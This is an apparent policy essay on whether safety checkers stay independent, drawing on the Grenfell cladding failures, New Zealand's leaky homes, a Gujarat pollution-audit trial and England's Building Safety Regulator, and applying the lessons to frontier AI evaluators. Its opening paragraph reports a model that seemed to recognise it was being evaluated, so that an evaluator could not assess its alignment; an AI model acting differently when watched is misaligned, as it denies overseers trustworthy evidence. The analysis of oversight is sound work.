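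Sometimes a test may not give an evaluator enough evidence for a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. If the law required a favourable outside assessment before release, the developer would then have to wait. If the law only required the developer to commission an assessment, the developer could release the model without a verdict.

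## Whether those who check stay independent of those they check

An outside checker protects the public only if it is willing to report bad news. Several of the bodies that tested, certified and approved cladding in England were paid by the firms whose work they judged, and the body that supervised some of them relied largely on what they chose to tell it. The government department responsible for the rules had no customers, yet it kept guidance in force despite repeated warnings that the guidance was dangerous. These failures had different causes and need different remedies, so the term "regulatory capture" does not fit them all.

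### Certificates in the manufacturers' words

The British Board of Agrément (BBA) charges manufacturers to assess and certify their products. In January 2008 it certified the Reynobond panels that contractors later put on Grenfell Tower, stating that they "could be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the BBA had no evidence that panels with a plain polyethylene core met Class 0. The BBA also had not asked for a fire test on panels folded into cassettes, the form used on the tower. A manager at Arconic, the manufacturer, had negotiated additions to the draft certificate. When the BBA reviewed the certificate between 2013 and 2015, Arconic ignored requests for information that its contract required it to answer, but the BBA continued to certify the panels.

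The BBA did even less work on Kingspan's K15 foam, issuing a certificate in October 2008 without assessing the foam's manufacture, test results or behaviour in a fire. In a version from July 2013, it wrongly stated that K15 met the official limit on combustible insulation. In both versions, the BBA advised designers to consult Kingspan, the company selling the foam, about its most dangerous use, on buildings over 18 metres.

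Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council building control departments, also certified K15, and Celotex's RS5000. It adopted the manufacturers' wording without proper checks and effectively ignored several warnings about its K15 certificates. For much of the time, the people drafting the certificates did not understand what the large-scale fire test was for. Council inspectors relied on these certificates when approving buildings.

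The Inquiry traced the BBA's failures to a conflict between attracting customers and investigating their products rigorously. Incompetence and deliberate deception by manufacturers also contributed. For some years nobody at the BBA had real expertise in how materials behave in fire, but that does not explain why it let a customer disregard its contract. The Inquiry examined only a few certificates, chosen for their connection with the fire, so it could not measure how common such failures were, but it doubted that these were isolated cases.

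The laboratory that ran the large-scale fire tests had similar trouble staying independent. The Building Research Establishment (BRE) was a government agency until it was privatised in 1997. After the K15 test that ended in an inferno in December 2007, BRE told Kingspan privately that the foam had kept burning once the flame source was out. But its report, as Kingspan wished, said only that the wall as a whole had failed. In 2014, after Celotex's first test wall failed, the manager of BRE's test hall advised the company on how to improve the design. In March that year he was also recorded during a test discussing with a Kingspan employee how to argue about the results.

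BRE had never trained this man in what independence required, and none of his managers had discussed with him what advice he could give. Training might have stopped him, but it probably would not have changed the 2007 report, because BRE had agreed to leave out what its client wanted omitted.

### The inspectors who waited for Kingspan

Builders in England can hire a private inspector instead of using the council. One such inspector, the National House Building Council (NHBC), checked a large share of new homes. It had no role in the Grenfell refurbishment, but its records provide some of the clearest evidence of commercial pressure in the Inquiry's report.

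In November 2013 NHBC's only qualified fire engineer, John Lewis, noted that Kingspan's successful test did not directly apply to any wall that differed from the one tested. At a meeting that month, outside consultants mentioned that other inspectors accepted desktop studies in place of a test. Within hours Lewis drafted a note allowing them. He had never come across such a study of an external wall, and NHBC did not ask any laboratory how to produce one. The Building Control Alliance adopted the note almost unchanged, and desktop studies became the third route to compliance available at Grenfell.

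NHBC also pressed Kingspan for more test evidence. In June 2014 it warned that it would have to reconsider accepting K15 foam if none arrived by the end of the month. The deadline passed and NHBC did nothing. Lewis told the Inquiry that changing position would have caused a storm in the industry. He added that it would have been futile, because councils would have accepted K15 anyway based on LABC's certificate.

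The Inquiry called this irresponsible, but Lewis had described a real problem with competition between checkers. An inspector who refuses a product may lose the customer without making the building any safer, because the next inspector will approve the product.

In 2015 NHBC began to demand proof of compliance, and kept receiving the same weakly argued desktop study with minor changes. This repetition led NHBC to stop asking for the studies for some common types of wall in July 2016. These included walls with K15 or RS5000 behind aluminium composite panels, if the panels had the right fire ratings. NHBC made this change despite the lack of large-scale tests on walls with such panels. It presented the new policy on 7 July 2016, the day the council issued the completion certificate for Grenfell Tower.

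The Inquiry concluded that an "irreconcilable tension" between regulation and commerce prevents a system of this kind from serving the public properly. There is strong evidence that commercial pressure influenced NHBC, but much weaker evidence that private inspectors do worse than councils, because the Inquiry did not compare their error rates. Councils also accepted K15, and the council surveyor who approved Grenfell had the same wish to "work with" applicants that Lewis acknowledged corrupted inspectors.

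English councils compete with private inspectors for work, so their record cannot show how inspectors behave without competition. The Scottish Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations* (2026) argues that Scotland avoids this problem because it does not mix public and private building control. Comparing how Scottish and English inspectors treated the same products would be a good test of that claim.

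In England, council and private building control bodies still compete. Planning Portal's *Building control at a turning point* (2026) counts nearly 250 council bodies and around 80 private ones. It reports an independent panel's view that pressure from clients can weaken both inspections and the will to enforce the rules. The panel wants to stop builders from choosing their inspector, according to Construction Management's *Building control report proposes changes to broken system*.

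In New Zealand, private certifiers competed with councils under the Building Act 1991 and needed official approval and insurance. As claims over leaky homes mounted, insurers became unwilling to cover leaks, and the certifiers left the business. The Building Act 2004 replaced them with accredited building consent authorities, almost all of which are councils.

The insurance requirement eventually removed certifiers that no insurer would cover, but only after the houses had been built. Private certifiers cannot fully explain the leaks, because councils approved the same kinds of wall and did not operate for profit.

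### An accreditation body that relied on trust

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), a non-profit company, assesses organisations that test, certify and inspect. It accredited both the BBA and BRE. UKAS gets most of its income from fees paid by the organisations it accredits. Its only power over them was to suspend or withdraw accreditation. Accreditation was voluntary, so a certification body could operate without it if its customers did not require it.

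UKAS's policy was to examine each activity at least once every four years, but between 2008 and 2016 it assessed the BBA's certification of walls and cladding only once, in 2009. There is a record of it watching only one large-scale fire test at BRE in the same period, in 2016. It rarely visited without notice, and it expected organisations to report their own serious errors. In 2014 the BBA learned that its K15 certificate contained a very serious misstatement about fire, but it neither told UKAS nor recorded the error where UKAS would have found it.

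After the Grenfell fire, UKAS sent a team to re-examine the BBA's Reynobond certificate. The lead assessor had worked for the BBA until 2012, for a time under the man who technically approved the certificate. UKAS's rules required a gap of only two years, so the assessor was eligible. The team reported that appropriate test data supported the certificate, but failed to notice that Arconic's results covered only riveted panels.

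In 2021 another UKAS assessor, John Leadbeater, found weaknesses in BRE's records and internal audits and suggested that a repeat might justify suspending part of its accreditation. BRE objected. UKAS replaced his report with a less critical version without consulting him, and later withdrew that version too. Leadbeater carried out the next assessment that summer and again made many adverse findings.

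The fees gave UKAS a reason to be lenient, but the Inquiry mainly criticised it for trusting too much. Even a completely independent assessor may find little wrong if visits are announced in advance and he samples records the organisation keeps about itself. Changing who paid UKAS would not have been enough, because it also needed to make surprise visits, watch more tests and examine the technical work behind the paperwork.

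### The warnings the government did not act on

In December 1999 a parliamentary committee told the government not to wait for a fatal fire before reducing the risks from some kinds of cladding. In 2001 polyethylene-cored panels burned violently in the government's own test. The department responsible for building regulations did not publish the result or warn the industry, and it left the Class 0 standard in Approved Document B. It knew by 2013 that many people in the industry misunderstood its guidance on external walls, and by February 2016 it knew of concerns that builders were routinely putting combustible insulation and such panels on tall buildings.

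Much depended on one relatively junior official, Brian Martin, who repeatedly failed to tell his superiors about serious risks. When NHBC asked him in June 2015 whether the guidance limited the combustibility of cladding panels, he said he could not give a formal view. Two days after the fire, he asked an NHBC manager to state publicly, as an independent expert, that panels with polyethylene cores did not comply with the guidance, but she declined.

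BRE could have warned the department more clearly, but after privatisation it worked as a contractor, and the department had made clear that BRE should not volunteer policy advice. Ministers were also determined to cut regulation. The Inquiry found that this policy so dominated the department's thinking that even matters affecting the safety of life were "ignored, delayed or disregarded".

Manufacturers of combustible products benefited from all this, as they would have if they had captured the department. However, the department also refused things that industry wanted. It did not give NHBC the clear answer it asked for about the panels. Bodies in the fire sector largely agreed that the government should regulate fire risk assessors, but ministers preferred voluntary schemes. In its summary of the government's failures, the Inquiry blames inertia, poor oversight, a lack of resources and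 the policy of deregulation, and does not blame lobbying.

This looks more like neglect combined with a political priority than capture by industry. An elected government is entitled to decide that a rule's burdens outweigh its benefits. But nobody senior seems to have made that decision about Class 0, because warnings did not reach anyone with the authority to make it, and the department did not see monitoring the system as its job.

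Ministers can also be captured in a subtler way, by coming to put builders' costs ahead of residents' safety. This is hard to distinguish from sincerely believing that businesses face too many rules. Either way, making certification bodies independent of manufacturers would not have removed Class 0 from the guidance. Publishing the 2001 test might have led to its removal, because outsiders could then have asked why the guidance still allowed the panels.

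### A trial that changed who paid the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial of pollution audits that the researchers ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Unlike the building cases, the trial can show how the same checkers would have behaved with different incentives.

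Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to have an auditor measure their emissions three times a year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Under the scheme's rules, audit teams had to recertify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

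The trial covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
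- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the other plants, which allowed a comparison of the two systems.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid centrally |
|---|---|---|
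| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings for the same pollutant in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between reported and actual compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

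Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Some of the average effect also came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

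Because the four changes were introduced together, the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor known to be lenient would still get more work.

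Better information also mattered because the regulator used it. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Truthful audits might have changed little if plants had expected no penalty.

The trial is much stronger evidence about commercial dependence than the building inquiries, because it compared similar plants and, in part, the same auditors. It suggests that the BBA's problem could have been reduced without replacing the BBA, although certifying a product takes more judgement than measuring a plant's discharge.

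### Who checks frontier AI

Government institutes, such as the taxpayer-funded UK AI Security Institute, do not need developers' fees. But the UK institute has tested models before release under voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. The institute has become more open about its results. In May 2024 it used colours in place of the names of the five models it had tested, but it named the two Claude models in a more recent comparison.

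Some of the institute's senior staff came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously worked at OpenAI. These staff know things about frontier models that few civil servants do, and excluding them would make the institute less competent. But an evaluator who reviews former colleagues' work is in much the same position as UKAS's lead assessor at the BBA.

Government evaluators also answer to ministers, who may want investment from the companies being tested. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day. Four months later the US Commerce Department renamed its AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. These events show that public funding leaves evaluators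 exposed to political priorities, as it left England's building department, though they don't show that anyone softened a finding.

The European AI Office can rely on the Commission's legal powers instead of developers' goodwill. The tests in the US federal scheme are classified, so outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the government runs them.

METR, a private evaluator, relies on donations. It says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models. It needs their consent to see confidential material, and they can attach conditions. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI.

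METR has still published criticism of a developer, including its finding that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not support its own conclusion. This criticism is good evidence that an evaluator can stay critical while depending on a company for access. It does not show what METR would do if a company threatened to withdraw access, and outsiders cannot see what a developer has asked an evaluator to leave out.

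Payment has already caused a problem with one AI benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and its agreement with Epoch kept the funding secret until around the time OpenAI announced its high score in December 2024. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access, but readers did not know about the relationship and so could not take it into account when judging the score.

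The auditors that developers will hire under the Illinois law and the White House accord are in a weaker position than METR, because the developer chooses and pays them, as the plants did in Gujarat. A rule that auditors must be "independent" can exclude one that owns shares in the developer, but the auditor will still want to be hired again.

### The case for private verifiers

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills in Congress would assign testing to independent verification organisations. In 2019, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an early version of this idea. Governments would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and each developer would buy oversight from one of them. A verifier's independence depends more on whether the developer can choose it than on whether it is a private company.

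There is a good case for private verification. Private organisations can pay more than most governments and hire faster, which matters when the necessary skills are scarce. Competition could encourage them to develop better tests. A minister would also find it harder to silence several verifiers than a single public agency. The history of Class 0 shows how badly a government can handle warnings when nobody outside it has the evidence.

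A public body that certifies products also has a conflict of interest, because it may hesitate to admit that its certificates were wrong. The UK government made a similar argument when it rejected the Inquiry's proposal that the construction regulator should certify products. The government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) says this would create "a new conflict of interest within the regulator". The government has instead proposed to license certification bodies and make them follow a statutory code.

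The Gujarat trial also supports private verification, since private auditors did the work under both systems, but it supports a version in which the developer neither chooses the verifier nor negotiates the fee. If developers could choose from a list of licensed verifiers, a lenient verifier would attract business unless the government noticed and withdrew its licence, a power similar to the one UKAS had over the BBA and did not use.

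The small number of AI developers makes it harder for verifiers to stay independent. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms served hundreds of plants, and auditors still misreported to keep customers. A verifier that earned its income equally from six AI developers would lose a sixth of it if one left. Paying verifiers centrally would remove that threat. Assigning them to developers at random would help less than it did in Gujarat, because the same few verifiers and developers would keep meeting, and a verifier's staff might hope to work for a developer later.

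Repeat checks are also harder to design for AI. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the hacking tests on the same version of a model, without seeing the first team's results, and large differences would be worth investigating. But a judgement that a risk is acceptable can't be checked by repeating a measurement, such as by taking a second sample from the same pipe. If verifiers earned more for agreeing with a second reviewer, they would have a reason to guess the reviewer's opinion instead of forming their own.

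## What the reformed building regimes have achieved

New Zealand and England both kept their outcome-based rules after these failures but changed the guidance and the checkers. England also banned combustible materials from the walls of tall blocks of flats. It is still unclear how much safer new buildings are as a result. Some new homes in New Zealand still leak, but nobody knows what share. England now has a regulator that reads a developer's argument before work starts, but it usually takes far longer than the law allows, and none of the new towers it has approved has reached the final check.

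### New Zealand's guidance and checkers after 2004

The Building Act 2004 abolished the Building Industry Authority and gave its work to a government department. Outside assessors now regularly review the procedures and staff of the accredited councils that issue building consents. Since 2012 only licensed practitioners may carry out or supervise work that affects a house's structure or its resistance to rain.

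The guidance on rain became much more detailed. Under the version of E2/AS1 that followed the Hunn inquiry, a designer scores each outside wall on six features that affect its risk of leaking, such as exposure to wind, the width of the eaves and the design of any deck. A wall with a high score needs a drained cavity, and the guidance doesn't cover walls with very high scores. Officials also changed the durability guidance in 2004 so that most wall frames again needed treated timber.

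These changes restored most of the defences that New Zealand houses had lost in the 1990s. The legal requirement is still "adequate" resistance to moisture, and a designer can still propose a sealed wall as an alternative solution. But the council now has a detailed, proven design to compare that wall with, as Hunn and colleagues had recommended.

### Whether new homes still leak

Some new homes still leak. BRANZ's *Industry perceptions of weathertightness failure in residential construction* used a survey, focus groups and interviews to ask people in the industry why. Their answers pointed to a "systems failure", in which the way the industry works undermines the quality of its buildings. This suggests that better guidance was not enough. However, the study collected opinions rather than moisture readings, so it cannot show how common leaks are in new homes.

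PwC's forecast of 42,000 failures does not settle the question either, because it covered homes built up to 2008, most of them under the 1991 Act. Rot can also stay hidden for many years, so a house finished in 2015 could look sound today and still have a rotting frame.

A better test would measure moisture inside the walls of a random sample of recent houses. Even then, New Zealand would lack a good baseline, because the 2002 inspections did not use a random sample.

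### A bill to change who pays

New Zealand's government wants to change who pays when a building fails. At present, an owner can recover the whole loss from any one party at fault. Under the Building Amendment Bill, each party would pay only its own share. In the earlier example of a NZ$300,000 award, a council that was 20% responsible would pay NZ$60,000 even if the builder and the designer had both gone out of business. The owner would then lose the other NZ$240,000 unless insurance covered it.

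The bill therefore makes insurance compulsory. The New Zealand Government's *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026) lists warranties for most new homes and for major renovations worth NZ$100,000 or more, and professional indemnity insurance for designers and engineers. The commission behind the 1991 reforms proposed a guarantee similar to the warranty, but the government dropped it. Insurers may not want to provide this cover. In the 2000s they stopped covering private certifiers for leaks, and RNZ (2025) reported that they saw "challenges" in the new approach, while councils and builders largely supported it.

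According to the explanatory note to New Zealand's *Building Amendment Bill*, the change should also reduce "defensive practices that add cost and delay". A council that no longer risks paying all the damages might stop asking for unnecessary paperwork, but it might also scrutinise building work less closely.

The New Zealand Parliament's *Building Amendment Bill* (2026) passed its first reading on 2 July 2026 but is not law. A select committee must report on it by 29 December. New Zealand has scheduled a general election for 7 November, and unfinished bills lapse at an election unless the new Parliament revives them.

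Other reforms are meant to speed up consents and inspections. In 2025 ministers announced that councils would have to carry out 80% of inspections within three working days. The bill would let the country's 69 building consent authorities combine their work, and larger authorities could afford more specialists. It would also create a 10-day consent for new homes with solar power or other sustainable features. But some councils in the leaky-homes years judged staff by how quickly they issued consents, and a speed target could again discourage careful checks.

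### The Hackitt review and the ban on combustible walls

After the Grenfell fire, the UK government asked Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer and former chair of the Health and Safety Executive, to review building regulation in England. Her final report, in May 2018, described an industry in which people did not know who was responsible for safety and competed to build as cheaply as possible. She wanted to keep outcome-based rules because she believed detailed prescriptive rules let designers and builders avoid thinking for themselves. She proposed that a new regulator examine tall residential buildings at fixed points during design and construction, and that their owners then maintain a safety case.

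Ministers banned combustible cladding in December 2018, although Hackitt had not recommended a ban. The ban applies to new external walls on blocks of flats and some other buildings with a storey at least 18 metres above the ground. Everything in these walls must have one of the two best European fire ratings, A1 or A2-s1,d0, apart from listed exceptions such as seals and window frames. In 2022 the government banned panels with plain polyethylene cores on new walls of buildings of any height.

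The ban is a prescriptive rule inside an outcome-based code. Requirement B4(1) still applies, so a designer who complies with the ban must also make sure that the wall as a whole resists fire adequately. Arconic gave its buyers a misleading Class B rating for the panels, but even that rating would have been too low under the ban. John Hoban, the council's surveyor at Grenfell, could therefore have rejected the panels without discovering the hidden test results.

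The 2018 ban starts at 18 metres, so it doesn't cover a block whose top floor is at 17 metres, though fire can trap people there too. The fire safety of that block's walls depends on B4(1), the guidance and a competent checker.

### What an applicant must show at Gateway 2

The Building Safety Act 2022 put most of Hackitt's plan into law. It created the Building Safety Regulator (BSR), which acts as building control for "higher-risk" buildings, so their developers can no longer choose who checks their work. Higher-risk buildings are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and contain at least two homes. Hospitals and care homes of that height also count during design and construction.

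The regulator checks a project at three gateways. Gateway 1 is part of planning permission, Gateway 2 comes before construction and Gateway 3 comes before anyone moves in. Since October 2023 an application at Gateway 2 has worked broadly as follows:

1. The client appoints a principal designer and a principal contractor, and declares that it has checked their competence.
2. The applicant submits drawings and a compliance statement. The statement explains how the design meets each relevant requirement of the Building Regulations, which standards the designers used and why these suit the building.
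3. A fire and emergency file sets out the fire precautions, the plan for evacuation and the assumptions behind them.
4. Further plans explain how the contractor will keep to the approved design, control and record changes, and report dangerous incidents.
5. The regulator first checks that the application is complete. If it is, specialists in fire, structures and building control assess the design.
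6. The regulator approves the application, approves it with requirements, or rejects it. Construction cannot lawfully start without approval, and major changes to the design need a new one.

For a wall like Grenfell's, the compliance statement would have to explain how the cladding satisfied B4(1). The regulator could refuse to let work begin until the statement did so, a power that the council at Grenfell lacked.

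Two weaknesses remain. The first is that applicants do not have to submit a fire safety strategy, the document that Exova never finished, although the fire and emergency file covers some of the same ground. The UK government said in its response to the Inquiry that applicants already had to submit a strategy, but corrected this in September 2026.

The second is approval with requirements, which lets an applicant provide some details after the regulator has approved the project. This is practical because a contractor may not have chosen every component of a tower before digging the foundations. But it relies on a promise of later analysis, as the Grenfell application did. The regulator has to track each promise and stop the relevant work if the analysis does not arrive.

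### What a safety case report for an occupied tower contains

The Act also requires a safety case report for each higher-risk residential building that people already live in. The person or company responsible for the building's structure and shared areas has to write it and keep it up to date. It covers two dangers, the spread of fire and structural failure, and contains:

- a description of the building, including its height, structure, wall materials and evacuation plan
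- the ways in which a fire could spread or the structure could fail, with the likely consequences
- the measures that prevent or limit each danger, and evidence that they work
- the arrangements for maintaining those measures and for responding to an emergency.

Suppose a 20-storey block has a "stay put" policy that relies on the flats' front doors to hold back smoke and flames. The owner inspects 40 doors and finds that six do not close properly. The doors' original fire certificate is no longer enough to support the policy. The report would have to record the fault, say when the owner will repair the doors, estimate how many of the uninspected doors have the same problem and explain what protects residents in the meantime.

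The regulator calls in buildings in stages and issues a certificate if the owner is meeting its duties. It has less leverage here than at Gateway 2, because refusing a certificate does not remove the danger or rehouse the residents. It can order the owner to make repairs and prosecute if the owner does not.

### How long the regulator takes

The law gives the Building Safety Regulator 12 weeks to decide on an application for a new tower and eight weeks for work to an existing one, unless the applicant agrees to wait longer. The regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) covers the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026.

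| Type of application at Gateway 2 | Decisions | Approved | Median time | Legal limit | Cases still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New towers and conversions | 42 | 95% | 20 weeks | 12 weeks | 183 |
| Repairs to unsafe external walls | 122 | 93% | 32 weeks | 8 weeks | 292 |
| Internal refurbishment | 218 | 91% | 30 weeks | 8 weeks | 1,116 |

Another 21 decisions concerned health service buildings, of which the regulator approved 18. The overall approval rate was 92%.

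The regulator has become much faster at handling new towers since it set up an Innovation Unit for them in August 2025. According to Fire Safety Matters' *“Gateway 2 approvals rise to 82%” reports Building Safety Regulator* (2026), after a year the median time had fallen from 43 weeks to 22, and the approval rate had risen from 39% to 91%. However, the regulator now tracks its most complex cases separately, and those took a median of 32 weeks in the spring.

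Applications for internal refurbishments have fared worse. The regulator received 470 new ones in the 12 weeks to November and decided 218. Another 257 were withdrawn or returned as invalid in the previous quarter. Clearing the 1,116 open cases would take about 28 weeks at those combined rates, even with no new applications.

The queue also affects safety directly, because owners of taller buildings need Gateway 2 approval before they replace dangerous cladding. At the end of July 2026, the UK government was monitoring 4,697 residential buildings over 11 metres tall with unsafe cladding, and owners had finished repairs on only 39% of them. Many of these buildings are too low to need Gateway 2 approval, and disputes over money have also caused long delays. Where approval is required, residents typically wait more than seven months for a decision with the dangerous cladding still in place.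 Law360's *UK Introduces Legislation To Speed Unsafe Cladding Repairs* reports that the government has since introduced a bill with criminal penalties for people who obstruct repairs. The bill would not speed up the regulator's review of applications.

### Why applications fail, and why more now pass

The approval rate leaves out applications that never reach a decision. Between 11 May and 1 August 2026 the regulator decided 340 applications and approved 82% of them, but another 300 were invalid or withdrawn, as the trade body FIS (2026) pointed out. Only about 44% of the applications that left the queue were therefore approved.

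An application is invalid if it lacks something the law requires, often a whole document, and is rejected if it is complete but does not show that the building would comply. The regulator has told applicants that common faults include giving too little detail on fire and structure, and naming a standard without explaining how the design meets it. Critics of outcome-based rules would expect weak arguments like these, which at Gateway 2 at least delay the applicant.

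The Building Safety Regulator can reject bad applications quickly. In its *Building control approval application data April to June 2026* (2026), the four rejections of new towers took a median of six weeks, and the 33 approvals took a median of 22. Four cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the regulator spends most of its time on applications that might pass.

Approvals may have risen for several reasons. Applicants have had three years to learn what the regulator wants, and it reports that well-prepared applications move about 50% faster. The regulator has also changed how it works. In November 2025 it approved 73% of applications, many with requirements, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building Control Approval application data* (2025). A month later, its *Building control approval application data December 2025* (2025) explained that difficult older cases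 were being managed to a resolution "rather than being rejected".

Helping an applicant correct a design can make a building safer, but it can also lead the checker to act as the applicant's partner rather than as an independent check, as happened at Grenfell. The regulator's specialists are far better able to spot faults than Hoban was, but they are also under pressure. Ministers want 1.5 million new homes, and the regulator reports in its own headline how many homes it has "cleared".

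The figures cannot show whether the applications improved or the standard fell. The regulator could check by giving a random sample of approved applications to a second team not told the first decision, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated auditors' readings. If the second team rejected many of them, that would mean the standard had fallen or had never been consistent.

Completed buildings would be better evidence, but by November 2026, more than three years after the regime began, no new tower that had passed Gateway 2 had reached final assessment at Gateway 3. The 42 Gateway 3 decisions that quarter concerned other work. The regulator approved 31 applications, after a median of 21 weeks, and returned 11 as invalid. It plans to publish figures on investigations and enforcement, which should show how often builders depart from approved designs.

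### What has become of the Inquiry's recommendations

The government is tracking 61 recommendations from the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, 58 from the second phase and three from the first. *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (MHCLG, 2026), an annual report from England's housing ministry, counted 12 as complete in February 2026 and forecast that 70% would be complete by the end of the year. By September, 30 (49%) were complete. The government expects to finish the rest by the end of 2029.

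Four of the recommendations bear most directly on who checks a building and what evidence they see.

| Recommendation | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| One regulator for the whole construction industry | The BSR became a separate body in January and will be the basis for the new regulator, which needs an Act of Parliament |
| Manufacturers disclose their full test histories | Accepted in principle; the government is considering responses to its plans and has yet to legislate |
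| Legal registration of fire engineers | An expert panel has defined the skills a fire engineer needs; registration needs an Act of Parliament |
| Independent review of commercial interests in building control | The panel has reported; the government has not decided which changes to make |

The official count makes progress look greater than it is. Nine of the 28 recommendations on the construction industry are complete, but these mostly concern reviews, advice and the organisation of government. For instance, the government met one by reviewing the definition of a higher-risk building, which it left unchanged. None of the nine requires a manufacturer to reveal a failed test, so a company in Celotex's position could still have no general legal duty to tell buyers that the first wall it tested had failed.

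The review of building control is another case in which a recommendation has been completed but the system has not changed. Outside the higher-risk regime, builders still choose their inspector. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), chaired by Hackitt, proposed ending that choice and having fewer, larger public bodies carry out the legal duties of building control, with private firms still able to provide services. Under its proposals, builders could state a preference in the meantime. In its initial response, *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026), the UK government accepts the diagnosis but promises further analysis and, where needed, consultation.

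Revised fire guidance is also late. More than 500 people and organisations responded to a consultation on Approved Document B that closed in July, and the regulator now expects to recommend changes by March 2027.

The slowest reforms depend on specialists who are in short supply. The Inquiry wanted a registered fire engineer to write a fire safety strategy for every higher-risk project. The government accepts this, but it must first set up a register, which would be of little use if too few engineers qualified for it. It is offering universities £13 million to train more engineers. MHCLG's timetable puts the requirement in 2029, 12 years after the fire.

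### What it takes to read an argument

England's experience shows that a government can create a power to refuse projects much faster than it can find the staff to use it well. The BSR and the developers who apply to it both need fire and structural engineers. When the BSR had too few, projects were delayed and ministers came under pressure to speed up the regulator. The Building Control Independent Panel drew a similar lesson from the regulator's early years and advised the government to phase in further changes at a pace the system can absorb.

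The number of applications also varies widely from month to month. Developers submitted 64 applications for higher-risk buildings in September 2026, just before a new levy took effect, compared with 17 in July and six in October. A regulator with only enough staff for an average month would have fallen behind.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose six developers each release six models a year, and a proper review takes six specialists six weeks. The 36 reviews would require 1,296 weeks of specialist work, or about 30 full-time specialists working 44 weeks a year. If half of the models arrived in one quarter, the regulator would need nearly 60 specialists during that quarter. These numbers are invented, but existing AI bodies are small enough for a difference of this size to matter.

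| Body | Resources | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, across all its work | Can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can order changes and impose fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year in 2025, with more than 100 technical staff | None in law; tests models by agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, under its earlier name | None of its own in law; tests models by agreement |

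The powers and the expertise are in different institutions. The UK institute has many skilled testers but cannot compel a developer to do anything. The European AI Office has the strongest powers, but its staff also promote AI in industry and help enforce the rest of the AI Act, and only one of its units specialises in the safety of the most capable models. Outside experts could help the Office, though they may also work for the developers.

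Regulators are also short of time. The BSR takes a median of 20 weeks to assess a new tower, even though engineers have understood towers for decades. The US federal scheme gives the government up to 30 days with a new model. That may be enough to run a fixed set of hacking tests, but it is much less likely to be enough to work through a long argument for why a risk is acceptable, ask for missing evidence and check the answers.

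A shortage of reviewers could also be harder to notice under the EU's Code. In England a shortage creates a queue, because construction cannot start without approval. Developers complain, the regulator publishes its waiting times and ministers find more money. Signatories of the Code do not have to wait for the AI Office, so a shortage there would not create a queue. Reports could go unread for months without anyone outside the office knowing.

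## Where buildings and frontier models differ

A regulator that accepts a weak safety argument for an AI model will often learn of its mistake sooner than the councils that approved leaky walls did, and can sometimes have the model withdrawn within hours. But a rare catastrophe could come without warning and cause more damage than any developer could pay for. Outcome-based rules are therefore probably safer for AI than they were for buildings when harms are frequent and moderate, but riskier when harms are rare and enormous.

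| Difference | Buildings | Frontier AI | Effect on outcome-based rules for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Thousands, many of them small | A handful of expert developers | Safer against incompetence; riskier for gaming and capture |
| Fallback rules | Tested prescriptive standards | Few proven methods | Riskier |
| Pace | Builders used the same faulty designs for years | Developers replace models within months | Mixed: faults last less long, but so does evidence |
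| Reversibility | A bad wall stays until someone rebuilds it | Developers can withdraw hosted models but not released weights | Safer for hosted models; riskier for released weights |
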